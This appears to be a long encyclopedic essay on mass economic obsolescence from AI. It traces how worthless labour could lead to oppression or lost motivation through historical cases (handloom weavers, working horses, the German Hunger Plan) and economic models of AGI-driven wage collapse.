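# Mass economic obsolescence: oppression, lost motivation and the loss of human potential

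## What the claim says

Mass economic obsolescence is a hypothetical situation in which most people can no longer earn a living because nobody would pay enough for anything they can do. Novelists and social critics imagined it in the 1950s, when automatic machinery was new. The idea has returned with artificial intelligence, in arguments such as the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment.

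The missing wages are only the start of the worry. In its full form the claim is a chain:

1. Most people's work loses its value to anyone who might pay for it.
2. Those people lose leverage, meaning the power to win concessions by withholding something others need, such as work, taxes, military service or votes.
3. The people who still hold power oppress the rest, or let them sink.
4. Most people stop producing, learning and inventing.
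5. What they could have done never happens, and the loss is big enough to count as a catastrophe.

In this argument, worthless work can lead to lost potential in two separate ways, politically through lost leverage and psychologically through lost motivation. A government can shut out people who badly want to work. But lost motivation doesn't require oppression, since people with a comfortable income and full rights might still give up learning difficult things if no job would follow. Evidence against one of these paths therefore doesn't refute the other. If a government supported everybody generously, that would answer the political worry but not the psychological one, which might get worse if the free income saps people's motivation.

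The routes can also reinforce each other. A state that stops paying for schools will get fewer inventors, however keen its children are. Either route can also stop early, because people whose work has no economic value may still have votes or weapons. Whether lost potential amounts to a catastrophe depends on how long the loss lasts and on what one thinks makes a future valuable, so someone could accept every factual step and still reject the conclusion.

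### Obsolete, unemployed, poor

A person is economically obsolete when nobody would pay them a subsistence wage, the lowest wage a person can live on, however hard they worked and whatever training they took. An obsolete person may still be able to do useful work. For example, someone who can produce five dollars' worth of goods a day is obsolete if food and shelter cost ten dollars a day.

Mass economic obsolescence differs from ordinary unemployment, in which people could earn a living if business picked up or they moved to another town. It also differs from the loss of a trade. A typesetter who becomes a bus driver has lost a skill and probably some pride, but he still earns enough to live on.

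Economic obsolescence is also different from poverty, and either can occur without the other. A farm labourer may do valuable work but be poor because the landowner takes most of what he grows. An obsolete person with a pension or a family fortune may live very well. Small children and many very old people already count as obsolete in this sense, and they live on their families, their savings or the state. With mass obsolescence, however, the people who need support would far outnumber the people whose work could pay for it.

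The definition has no bearing on anyone's worth as a person. Rulers and employers have sometimes called whole populations superfluous, but this was their judgement, and it could be wrong even by their own standards.

### Two pictures from the 1950s

The American novelist Vonnegut (1952) gives an early picture of the condition in *Player Piano*. In his town of Ilium, New York, the machines run automatically, and any man who cannot do a job better than a machine goes to work for the government, either in the army or in the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps. In one scene, about forty men of the Corps stand around on a bridge while one of them fills a hole some two feet across. They have free speech, freedom of worship and the vote, but a visiting shah who sees them from his limousine asks who owns all these slaves. Taxes on the machines and on personal incomes fund the men's wages, so the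 wages are really transfers.

They aren't destitute. *"Player Piano" (Revisited) in the Age of AI* (2023), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, recounts a propaganda play in the novel about a former machinist. His weekly pay has dropped from $145 to $30, but the play's winning argument is that when he was well paid, only the rich had big televisions and automatic laundries. The post also quotes a character plotting a rebellion, who lists drug addiction, alcoholism and suicide among people with lifetime security. This is a novelist's guess, not evidence that such people would despair.

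*The Rise of the Meritocracy*, by the British sociologist Young (1958), is a mock history in which an official committee finds in 1988 that about a third of adults are "unemployable in the ordinary economy". Ashenden (2026) explains in *What Michael Young actually said* that the narrator is an invented Tory who admires rule by the able, which Young detested. The narrator's sneering at the "stupid" is part of what Young was attacking.

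The narrator of Young's story contrasts mass unemployment, which hits clever and stupid alike and which everyone understood, with a new selective kind that hits only people whose abilities the economy no longer needs. Hardly anyone noticed the new kind at first, because trade unions made employers keep redundant men on the payroll, some of them just watching the machine that had replaced them. Others drifted from job to job without counting as unemployed. If Young was right, unemployment figures would be a poor early warning of this kind of obsolescence.

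The other is that his third of adults are not quite obsolete. The state trains them as domestic servants in a Home Help Corps that passes ten million members by the end of the century, with set wages and a normal limit of 48 hours a week. Busy professionals still want help with housework and cooking, so there is demand for their work, even if the state has to organize it. Obsolescence could stall at a halfway point like this for a long time.

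Both men wrote during the rise of the welfare state, and William Deresiewicz observed in The American Scholar's *Left Behind* that they therefore assumed everyone would get some share of what the machines made. They imagined people feeling useless but not starving. The two books therefore illustrate the psychological route well but the political route rather poorly, because there the question is why anyone would keep handing out that share.

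### Exploitation and exclusion

The most useful tool for the political route comes from Erik Olin Wright's theory of class. His *Foundations of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition* sets three conditions for exploitation. First, the exploiters are materially better off because the exploited are worse off. Second, this happens because the exploiters keep the exploited away from productive resources, such as land. Third, the exploiters gain by taking part of what the exploited produce with their labour.

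Where the first two conditions hold and the labour is missing, Wright speaks of "nonexploitative economic oppression". A shorter name for it is exclusion: oppression in which the oppressor would be materially no worse off if the oppressed were gone. (Wright himself uses that word for the barring of people from resources, which happens in both kinds.)

Wright's example is the treatment of indigenous people by European settlers. In both North America and southern Africa, settlers got rich by driving people off the land. South African settlers then depended on them, first as tenant farmers and farm labourers and later as mineworkers. Wright argues that because settlers in North America did not depend on Native Americans in this way, they could pursue a strategy of genocide when Native Americans resisted. He points out that nineteenth-century Americans said the only good Indian was a dead one,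 and that no employer has ever said this of workers. *Exploitation and Oppression in Erik Olin Wright's Social Theory* (Peschanski, 2012) quotes a blunter version from 1994, in which Wright wrote that excluders "would be happy if the oppressed simply disappeared".

Comparing two regions is a weak test, because they differed in many ways besides the demand for labour. The mechanism behind the comparison is more convincing. People always keep some control over how hard they work, so an exploiter has to pay for supervisors and punishments or win some cooperation by treating them less harshly. Being able to force this choice on an exploiter is a form of power. Wright attributes it to human beings being "conscious agents, not robots", which implies that workers would lose this power if employers could use robots instead.

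When labour becomes useless, the motive to exploit workers disappears, because nobody profits from enslaving a person whose work is worth less than his food. This is a real gain for the workers, but the reason to keep them alive and well disappears too.

People's uselessness does not by itself give others a reason to harm them, though. Wright's settlers had a reason because they wanted the land. People without useful work still need housing and food, and perhaps public money, so others will often have something to gain from pushing them aside, but how much will vary a lot. Where there is little to gain, neglect seems more likely than violence.

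Peschanski, following Marx, objects that "superfluous" people may be necessary after all. Employers benefit from unemployed workers because they can hire them when needed and because their presence keeps employed workers anxious. This is right about ordinary unemployment, and it is a good reason to distrust an employer or official who calls people surplus. The objection is much weaker against full obsolescence, because unemployed people threaten a worker's job only if they could take it over, and obsolete people could not do so for a wage they could live on.

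### What a ruler gets for the money

Even a ruler who cares only about wealth and staying in power has two reasons to spend money on the population's health and schooling. Healthy, educated people produce more for the ruler to tax, and people who live decently are less likely to overthrow the ruler.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose spending 100 on schools and clinics raises output by 400. At a tax rate of 30%, the ruler gets 120 back and is 20 ahead, so the spending pays even if the population is completely docile.

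Now suppose machines do most of the work, and spending the same 100 raises output by only 50. The tax brings in 15, so the ruler loses 85. Only the threat of overthrow can justify the spending. If an overthrow would cost the ruler 2,000, each percentage point cut from the chance of one is worth 20, so the spending is worthwhile only if it cuts that chance by at least 4.25 percentage points (85 divided by 20).

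In general, the ruler spends when

$$t\,\Delta Y + \Delta p\, L \;\geq\; C$$

where $C$ is the cost of the spending, $\Delta Y$ the extra output, $t$ the tax rate, $\Delta p$ the fall in the chance of overthrow and $L$ what an overthrow would cost the ruler. Obsolescence shrinks $\Delta Y$. If it shrinks all the way to zero, the spending in the example has to buy a full five points of safety.

Threat is also a less reliable reason than return, because a ruler can buy safety in other ways. Suppose the schools and clinics would cut the chance of overthrow by six points, worth 120. That is more than their net cost of 85, so the ruler would build them. But if guards costing 40 would cut the chance by the same amount, the ruler would hire guards instead. In the earlier case, where output rose by 400, the ruler might well hire guards too, but would still build the schools and clinics because they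 pay for themselves. Vonnegut seems to have seen that a ruler can rely on guards. In his America, even soldiers get no firearms until they have landed overseas, and at home only the police and plant guards carry them.

Economic return is also a limited reason to invest in people, because it justifies spending only on what raises output. A mine owner may want nothing more from workers than strength and the ability to read a warning sign.

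No actual government acts on this calculation alone. Courts can hold a state to a pension it has promised. Rulers may feel sorry for people, or believe on religious or political grounds that they owe them a living. Elections let people remove a government without the danger of an uprising, which makes the threat of removal much easier to carry out as long as votes are counted honestly. Old-age pensions show how much the calculation leaves out, since states pay them to people who will mostly never work again and whose future taxes come nowhere near covering the cost. It is hard to say how far this rests on conviction and how far on the fact that pensioners vote and everyone else expects to grow old.

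Much of the disagreement about the political route is over whether law, conviction, sympathy and elections would still restrain rulers who no longer needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. These restraints have mostly worked in societies where rulers had that need, and they may or may not have depended on it.

### Whose potential

"Lost potential" can mean the loss of individual potential (what particular people could learn, make or become) or of humanity's potential (the value of the best long-run futures still open to humanity). Confusing the two makes the claim sound stronger than it is.

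A generation could waste its talents watching television without harming humanity's long-term prospects, because its grandchildren could take up mathematics again. People could also lead full and cultivated lives under an arrangement that quietly closed off every better future. For wasted individual potential to become a loss of humanity's potential, the damage has to last, which usually requires some form of lock-in, a state of society that is very hard to reverse. Only then does the term existential catastrophe apply, meaning an event that destroys humanity's potential or drastically and permanently reduces it.

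Historical cases can test single links in the chain, but none tests the whole of it. Handloom weavers and working horses test whether machines can push the value of work below the cost of staying alive, and what happens next. German planning in the occupied East from 1941 to 1944 tests how officials treat people they have classed as surplus, and whether a labour shortage changes their minds. Comparing South Africa before and after 1994 helps to separate the leverage people get from working from the leverage they get from voting. Oil states test the ruler's calculation, because their rulers can live on oil revenue and need little from their people.

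For the psychological route, the Austrian village of Marienthal provides evidence of what people do when they lose their work and are also poor. Studies of people who received an income without having to work help separate the effects of losing work from those of poverty. Research on who becomes an inventor bears on how much ability already goes to waste while most people's work still has economic value.

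## Handloom weavers and working horses

In the early nineteenth century, the trade of British handloom weavers lost almost all its value, but employers still wanted people for other work. A century later, the labour of working horses lost all its value, because nobody had other work for them. Most of the reassuring historical examples involve workers like the weavers, but people who predict mass economic obsolescence expect human labour to lose its value as the horses' did.

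### How machines made the weavers rich and then poor

Manufacturers mechanised spinning before weaving. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. Yarn became cheap, which increased the demand for weavers. Many people took up weaving because they could learn it quickly and do it at home. According to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017), one British man in ten was weaving cotton by the early nineteenth century, and weavers earned two or three times as much as labourers.

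Allen argues that this prosperity led to the power loom. The first commercially useful model, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, averaged 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, while a good handloom weaver managed about 65. It was still profitable, partly because mill owners could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day with cheaper female workers, and partly because handloom weavers had become so expensive. Allen calculates that a power loom broke even at 33 picks a minute at the cloth prices of those years. If weavers had still earned only as much relative to building labourers as they did around 1770, it would have needed about 70, and inventors might have given up.

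He tests this against Ulster, where linen weavers worked for about a shilling a day. Manufacturers there did not adopt the power loom until the Famine of the 1840s killed or drove away so many people that wages rose. Low pay can therefore delay mechanization for decades, though the workers whose jobs it protects stay poor.

Allen gives these estimates for cotton weaving in Britain:

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
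|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | about 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | about 109,000 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | about 250,000 | 43,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Pay fell much earlier than employment. In the wage series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, a handloom weaver earned 240 old pence (one pound) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Cotton factory workers' pay stayed at around 120 pence from 1806 to 1820. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers were petitioning for help at the time and had a reason to exaggerate, but unsympathetic witnesses described the same decline.

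The power loom can't explain all of this. By 1820 weavers had lost more than half their pay, yet machines wove only a tenth of the cloth. The number of handloom weavers had risen by 30% since 1806, so overcrowding probably did much of the early damage, and the power loom then made recovery impossible. (Allen puts the collapse later, after 1817, which would leave more of the blame with the machine.)

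In 1832, power looms made more than half of all cotton cloth, but 227,000 people still wove by hand. They competed with the machines by accepting lower pay. Their obsolescence, like the selective unemployment in Young's satire, would hardly have appeared in unemployment figures, because they were working harder than ever.

### Why they stayed, and where their children went

Most male handloom weavers had no mill job open to them, at least until factory work expanded in the 1820s. In 1820 cotton mills employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, against 240,000 handloom weavers, and the owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Historians have often put the weavers' persistence down to pride instead. Many weavers no doubt did hate the idea of going into a mill, which meant bells, overseers and a loss of standing. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English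 Working Class*, described a weaving household that worked together, chose its own mealtimes and could talk or sing at the loom.

The fall lasted about as long as a working life. Someone who took up the loom at fifteen in 1800 would have been 65 in 1850. By then, on Allen's figures, a building labourer earned three or four times as much as a handloom weaver, and the weavers were down to what he calls bare-bones subsistence. The comparison also shows that ordinary physical labour had kept its price while the weavers' skill had lost nearly all its value. Acemoglu and Johnson find no mass unemployment in these decades, although average real wages hardly moved until the 1830s and workers' gains became widespread only after about 1850.

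Many of the weavers' children probably went into the mills, since women and children made up most of the early factory workforce. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) finds that factory owners continued to value children's labour until at least the middle of the century, despite new machines and the first Factory Acts.

English bootmaking, which was mechanized later than weaving, suggests that an occupation can disappear without many dismissals. Hillary Vipond used census records from 1851 to 1911 to study bootmakers as machines took over their work. About 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared, but few working bootmakers lost their jobs, according to her abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026). Instead, young men stopped entering the trade. The weavers fared much worse, though their children could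 also stay out of their parents' trade.

Women who spun by hand often had no such way out. An Oxford working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, finds that the destruction of hand spinning hurt women and their households from the 1780s until at least the mid-1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson repeat the older view that the growing cotton trade soon absorbed displaced spinners. Both accounts could be right if families in Lancashire could switch to weaving while women in farming villages had no other work. Allen quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who wrote in the 1820s about a Cotswold village that had lost its spinning. Mocking the economists' phrase, Cobbett wrote that the women and girls there had become "surplus popalashon".

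The historian Schneider notes in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that many economists doubt whether technology has ever caused large and lasting job losses. The spinners look like the best counterexample, though even they lived among people whose work was still in demand.

### Soldiers and workhouses

The weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and the House of Commons turned them down in 1808. When workers took to breaking machines instead, Parliament passed the Frame-Breaking Act of 1812, which made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking frame, the machine Midland knitters used. According to the historian Eric Hobsbawm, the government sent 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, as the machine-breakers called themselves, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In 1819, when fewer than one man in ten could vote, perhaps 60,000 people met in Manchester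 to demand a reformed Parliament, many of them angry about weavers' pay. Cavalry broke up the meeting in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The law also banned trade unions until 1824, while mill owners could agree not to hire each other's workers.

The Poor Law of 1834 treated the poor as a cost. Many parishes had been topping up low wages, but under the new law able-bodied people were supposed to get help only inside a workhouse, where life had to be worse than that of the poorest independent labourer. Officials in the textile towns often ignored this and went on giving weavers small sums at home. In 1841 a royal commission on the handloom weavers offered them little except advice to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

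All this was harsh, but employers wanted these people's labour. Making relief unpleasant pushes the poor into jobs only if jobs exist, and the Poor Law Commission helped to move families from southern farming counties to the northern mill towns. An official who thought the poor permanently useless might still have cut their relief to save money, but he wouldn't have paid for them to move to Lancashire. In Wright's terms, this treatment is closer to exploitation than to exclusion.

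### How British workers got the vote

British workers later gained the vote, a form of leverage that didn't depend on their wages. Parliament extended it to more middle-class men in 1832, to many urban workers in 1867, to most rural labourers in 1884, and in 1918 to all men and to most women over thirty.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain such reforms by the threat of revolt. Suppose a slump brings angry crowds into the streets. The rich could promise them money, but the crowds know the rich will have no reason to keep paying once the protests end, so the promise doesn't calm them. The vote is a better promise because it lets the poor claim money later, when they can no longer threaten revolt. On this theory, the rich extend the vote when revolt is a serious but temporary danger and repression would be worse for them than sharing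 power.

The theory fits 1832 well. Farm labourers had smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830, Paris had just had a revolution, and crowds had burned buildings in Bristol and Nottingham. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, 2015) found that places with Swing riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831.

The theory fits later events less well. The Chartists, who wanted the vote for all men and had many handloom weavers among them, presented a petition in 1842 that they said had more than three million signatures. Parliament rejected it, and soldiers and police contained the movement until it faded after 1848. The unrest of 1866, when a crowd pulled down the railings of Hyde Park, was milder, yet Parliament passed a large reform the next year. Defenders of the theory can reply that repression was still easy in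 the 1840s. That may be right, but a theory that can explain both outcomes this way is hard to test.

Party competition explains the 1867 reform at least as well. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the Commons, accepted amendments that let in far more voters than his first bill because he wanted to beat the Liberals. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) give another explanation that doesn't depend on fear. When there are many more voters, politicians can no longer win seats by handing out jobs and favours, and have to offer things that benefit everyone, such as sewers. Part of the elite wanted the sewers, understandably, since cholera spread beyond poor streets. Acemoglu and Johnson report that in parts of Manchester 33 privies served more than 7,000 people.

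So the threat of revolt seems to explain 1832 well, 1867 partly and 1884 poorly, since there was hardly any threat that year.

None of these explanations explicitly requires voters to be economically useful. Parties want votes from anyone who has them, and people whose work is obsolete can still riot. But the men who gained the vote in 1867 were mostly artisans and factory workers, who could also strike, and a government that shot them would have been shooting workers the economy needed. The handloom weavers had protested for half a century, but most died or changed trades before the vote arrived, and only about 10,000 were left by 1860. We therefore can't tell from the British case whether people without economic value could win the vote.

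### The horses

The first machines also increased demand for horses. Railways took over long journeys, but goods and passengers still needed horses to reach the station. Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), puts the peak of working horses in Britain at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the steam engine was introduced. After motor vehicles arrived, the number fell to fewer than two million by 1924. American farms had some 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about three million by 1960.

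Clark points out that there was always some wage at which all those horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Owners sent some horses to slaughter and stopped breeding others. Young men similarly stopped becoming bootmakers, but they could work in mills, while horses had no other work to move to. Feed was expensive because it took land. At the peak, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew food for horses and mules, and a farmer with a tractor could sell those crops instead.

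At a 1983 symposium of the American National Academy of Engineering, the economist Wassily Leontief said he expected human labour to lose its place as the most important factor of production, just as horses had lost theirs in farming when tractors arrived. *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, an essay sceptical of such fears, concedes that nobody could fairly call him a Luddite. He was concerned about how the income would be distributed.

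David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, had come to a similar view by 1821. Two years earlier, he had told the Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' misery changed his mind, since he had already heard the theoretical argument in 1817 and rejected it. In a private letter of 1821, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work people did, nobody would demand labour.

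### What an hour of work is worth

Ricardo's remark is slightly too strong. An employer will hire a person at some price, as Clark's horses show. Suppose a machine costs $2 an hour and makes ten shirts in that time, while a person makes one. Ten hours of the person's work replace one hour of the machine's, so the employer will pay at most $2 for all ten, or $0.20 an hour. In general the highest wage is

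$$w_{\max} = \frac{r}{k}$$

where $r$ is the hourly cost of the machine and $k$ is the number of people whose work it does. Somebody who works ten hours a day at $0.20 earns $2. If food and shelter cost $10 a day, this person is obsolete.

The usual answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The principle is correct, but the gain can be too small to live on. Suppose a machine can make ten shirts or 100 circuit boards an hour, and a person can make one of either. If the machine costs $2 an hour to run, its shirts cost $0.20 each and its boards $0.02. The person should make shirts, because the machine is ten times faster at shirts but 100 times faster at boards. If he sells a shirt for $0.19, the buyer saves a cent, and the seller can buy nine boards that would have taken him nine hours to make. But ten hours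 of work earns him only $1.90, and he needs $10.

The result changes if machines are scarce. Suppose nobody can build more for now, and boards sell for $1 each. An hour of machine time is then worth $100, and each shirt a machine makes means giving up ten boards, so the person can earn up to $10 an hour. Comparative advantage pays well only while machine time is expensive. In the example, a ten-hour day covers the cost of living only if a machine-hour costs at least $10.

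Cheap machines might also bring that cost down. If they built houses and grew food so cheaply that a person could live on $2 a day, the $0.20 wage would be enough. But houses and food also require land and energy, which machines can't increase at will and which the machines' owners also want. People who owned a field could grow their own food, but anyone else would have to rent one, competing with bidders who could put machines on it. This is more or less what happened to the horses.

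Wages could also hold up because customers want a human being. A machine that outplays every violinist is no substitute if the audience came to see a person play, so the ceiling of $r/k$ doesn't apply. Wages then depend on how much people with money spend on such services and how many others compete to provide them. If the owners of machines spent $500 billion a year on human care, company and performance, and 200 million people shared it equally, each would get $2,500, less than the $3,650 a year needed to live on $10 a day. Twice the spending would give each person $5,000, which would be enough. Young's Home Help Corps is an economy of this kind.

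### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024) put these forces into one model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh divide all work into elementary tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Machines or people can do the tasks below a line that rises every year, and only people can do those above it. Production needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor replacement for another.

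Automation pushes wages in both directions. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of whatever only people can do, but it also squeezes workers into fewer tasks. Investment helps wages, because more machines make the remaining human work scarcer by comparison. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than an equal amount of capital, as long as

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

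where $K$ is the stock of machines and other capital, $L$ the amount of labour and $\Phi$ the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, this holds until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%.

In an example with that ratio and tasks that are especially poor substitutes for one another, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Once machines can do about 83%, wages fall by roughly 85%. Until then, their long record of rising pay would give workers no reason to worry.

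Korinek and Suh then simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all | They rise more or less with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | They collapse after about three years |
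| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail stays human | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

The last scenario matters because pay collapses while there are still tasks that machines can't do. Machines take over so many tasks so fast that too many workers are left for the rest, and pay recovers only once investment catches up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

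The starting values in the simulations imply a wage of about 1.4 units. In a collapse, the wage falls by nearly two thirds to 0.5, the return on one unit of capital. A fall of that size would reduce a $60,000 income to about $21,000, which would be disastrous for someone with a mortgage but would not make them obsolete. The wage stops falling at 0.5 because production in the basic model needs only labour and capital, so a worker can still produce as much as before, however many machines are added.

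This floor no longer holds once production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh show that wages then end up equal to the cost of keeping a unit of capital in use, which is 0.14 on the same values. This happens even under business as usual. In their simulation, where a tenth of output goes to the owners of the scarce resource, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Machines in this model are never better than a person at a task both can do. If a machine did the work of ten people for the same price, the $r/k$ rule would cut the wage from 0.14 to 0.014. A wage below subsistence is therefore most likely when machines are very good, people can build as many as they like, and land or energy is short, as was the case for horses.

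Korinek and Suh also find that wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priests and judges. Slowing automation would help workers too, but would reduce output by a growing amount. In a version of their model where workers differ in skill, an ever smaller group of highly skilled workers earns ever more while most people's labour loses its value.

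### What people have that horses lacked

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied to Leontief in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that people, unlike horses, can own things and vote. Korinek and Suh assume ownership with little discussion. In their model, a single representative household supplies the labour and owns all the capital, so its income soars when wages collapse. Output ends up growing by 18% a year in the AGI scenarios, and anyone with decent savings would do very well, but someone with only debts would not. Ownership also depends on courts continuing to enforce it when others could make more money from the land, and Native Americans in Wright's example could not count on that.

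Voters could tax owners to support everyone else. But British workers won the vote while employers needed them, and it is unclear whether it would keep its force once employers no longer did.

History best supports the reply that people can learn new work. Horses had little else to offer once engines could pull things better, but the grandchildren of weavers became railway clerks and mechanics. Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks like these were the main reason wages finally rose after about 1850, and they argue that companies and governments can choose to develop technology that creates more of them. Korinek and Suh accept that new jobs keep appearing but argue that the elementary tasks within them are not new. Writing instructions for an AI system is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting, reading and judging, all of which people did before. If machines can already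 do each elementary task, they can do the new job as soon as it appears.

This is the main disagreement between those who expect us to fare like handloom weavers and those who expect us to fare like working horses. History supports Acemoglu and Johnson, because no past machine could do more than a small part of what people do, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that could do nearly all of it.

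Unlike horses, workers are also customers, but businesses could sell to others if workers lost their income. The money from everything an economy sells becomes somebody's income. If it goes to the owners of machines, companies can sell to them, to governments or to each other, and would make fewer cheap shoes and more yachts and power stations. No single company would raise wages to create customers, because it would bear the whole cost while other companies got most of the sales. A government could create customers for all companies at once by taxing the machines and handing out the money, but it would need a reason to do so.

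## German plans for a "surplus" population, 1941–1944

British officials made life hard for the poor, but they still moved families to towns where mill owners wanted them. By contrast, the German officials who planned the occupation of the Soviet Union in 1941 wanted its food but believed they had no use for tens of millions of its people. Their plan is therefore close to pure exclusion in Wright's sense.

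### The food arithmetic

Germany could not feed itself during a blockade, and Hitler believed that hunger at home had helped cause its defeat in the First World War. The *Memorandum* (1941) records a meeting on 2 May of state secretaries, the senior officials of the ministries. It starts from the premise that the Soviet Union must feed all German forces in the third year of the war, and adds that "zig Millionen" (tens of millions) would starve if Germany took what it needed. The English translation used at Nuremberg has only "many millions".

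Economic Staff East, the future economic administration, set out the reasoning in its agricultural guidelines, *Wirtschaftspolitische Richtlinien für Wirtschaftsorganisation Ost, Gruppe Landwirtschaft* (1941), issued on 23 May, a month before the invasion. Historians call the policy the Hunger Plan. Its main architect was Herbert Backe, a state secretary in the food ministry.

The planners noted that Russia had exported about 11 million tonnes of grain a year before 1914 but now exported only one or two million, although farmers were sowing more land. They concluded that harvests had not really grown and that the Soviet population was eating the grain that used to be exported. The population had risen from 140 million to 170.5 million, and the share living in towns had gone from about 10% to about 30%.

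They estimated that each person used 250 kilograms of grain and potatoes a year, measured as grain equivalent. They calculated that cutting this to 220 kilograms and giving horses a quarter less feed would free 8.7 million tonnes for export instead of one million. The cut in people's consumption would provide about 5.1 million tonnes (30 kilograms times 170.5 million people), and the cut in horse feed about 3.5 million.

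The plan would have starved tens of millions of people because of how it distributed the 12% cut. Shared evenly, the cut would not have caused starvation on that scale, since the planners put consumption before 1914 at only 170 kilograms per person. But Germany would seal off the fertile "black earth" region in the south from the forest zone in the north. The forest zone included Moscow and Leningrad and received five to ten million tonnes of southern grain a year. The planners wrote that many tens of millions of people there would become "superfluous" and would have to die or emigrate to Siberia. In the same document, they ruled out moving them by rail.

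The guidelines also reject rationing for the north because a ration would give the population a claim on the German administration.

Many of the "superfluous" people were skilled factory workers, but Economic Staff East considered Belgian and French factories more valuable to Germany and wanted Russian industry gone so that the south would buy German goods. Transcaucasia could not feed itself either, but the planners intended to supply it with food because it provided oil, cotton and manganese. They also wanted farm workers in the black-earth region to have tolerable living conditions, since production could not rise unless the workers had enough to eat.

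The planners did not judge populations by usefulness alone. The guidelines describe the Great Russians as a permanent enemy of Europe and provide for milder treatment of the Baltic countries and, if possible, Belarusians. We can't say what the planners would have done with an equally "useless" population that they liked.

### How much of the plan the Germans carried out

Historians disagree about how firmly the German leadership had agreed on mass starvation. Alex Kay argued in 2006 that the officials at the meeting of 2 May broadly endorsed it. *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* (Arnold and Lübbers, 2007) replies that the minutes record a demand by Backe, not a joint decision, and that General Georg Thomas, who had called the meeting, wanted to keep Soviet production going. But Arnold and Lübbers accept that Backe had Hitler's support and was prepared to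 let millions die. According to the guidelines, the highest authorities had approved them.

The Germans never carried out the plan in full, mainly because they lacked the means. They failed to take Moscow, and they had too few troops to seal off cities or stop people from walking to the villages to barter for food. They also worried about uprisings. They came closest at Leningrad, where about a million people died during the siege, and hunger also killed many people in Kyiv and Kharkiv. Timothy Snyder, in *Bloodlands* (2010), estimates that the occupiers starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens between 1941 and 1944, far fewer than the planners expected. That total includes prisoners of war, who were held behind barbed wire and, unlike civilians, couldn't look for food.

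### Soviet prisoners of war

By February 1942 the Germans had captured 3.4 million Soviet soldiers, of whom about two million were already dead. Of the 5.7 million captured over the whole war, about 3.3 million died. These figures come from *Labor Deployment of Soviet Prisoners of War*, a document edition by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The edition also reports that officials drastically cut rations in the eastern camps in October 1941, knowing that many prisoners would die. In November the army's quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, told a meeting of staff officers that prisoners who did not work had to starve.

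Historians dispute how much of this the army intended from the start. Christian Streit argued that it deliberately made no provision for feeding the prisoners, but Arnold and Lübbers regard that claim as disproved. Even if they are right, bad planning does not excuse the October cut in rations.

Nazi leaders had not wanted Soviet prisoners in Germany, because they saw them as a racial and political danger. By October 1941 the war economy was so short of workers that they changed their minds. In December the army high command sent camp commanders and businesses a leaflet on how to make starving men fit for work. It said that the ration could not be increased for the time being, and recommended dividing the hot meal into two servings, drying wet uniforms and heating the prisoners' quarters, because a cold body wastes food keeping warm.

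Hitler approved better treatment for prisoners in January 1942, according to USHMM's *Forced Labor*, and they then got slightly more food. By the museum's totals, deaths averaged more than 250,000 a month up to the beginning of February 1942 and roughly 33,000 a month from then until the end of the war. Deaths fell partly because of the demand for labour, but also because the weakest prisoners had already died, the winter ended, and the army never again captured so many men in such a short time.

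The demand for labour also gave the prisoners only limited protection. About 400,000 of them died in November and December 1941, after the change of policy had begun. Many employers and camp commanders refused to improve conditions. Death rates soared again in 1943 and 1944, when Germany still badly needed workers. *Soviet prisoners of war*, from nsdoku, Munich's museum on the history of Nazism, attributes over a million deaths to hard labour.

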